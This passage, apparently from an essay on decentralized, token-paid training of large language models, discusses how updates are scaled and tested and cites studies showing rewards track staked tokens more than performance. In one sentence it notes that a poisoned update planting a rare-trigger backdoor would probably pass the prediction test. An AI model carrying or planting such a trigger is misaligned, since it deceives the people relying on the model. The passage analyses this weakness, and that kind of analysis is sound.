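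The scaling would reduce the effect of the multiplied update in the ten-participant example. The prediction test should catch useless or destructive updates, but it has the same gap as PoFL's accuracy test. An update that improves the model on normal text and also trains it to respond to a rare trigger would probably pass.

The blockchain mainly coordinates strangers and pays them. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier run that trained a model of 1.2 billion weights and paid participants in tokens according to the measured value of their updates. Payment encourages useful work, but it may not always match the work closely. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025) analysed nearly two years of data from across the network and found that participants' earnings depended strongly on the tokens they had staked and only weakly on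 their performance scores.
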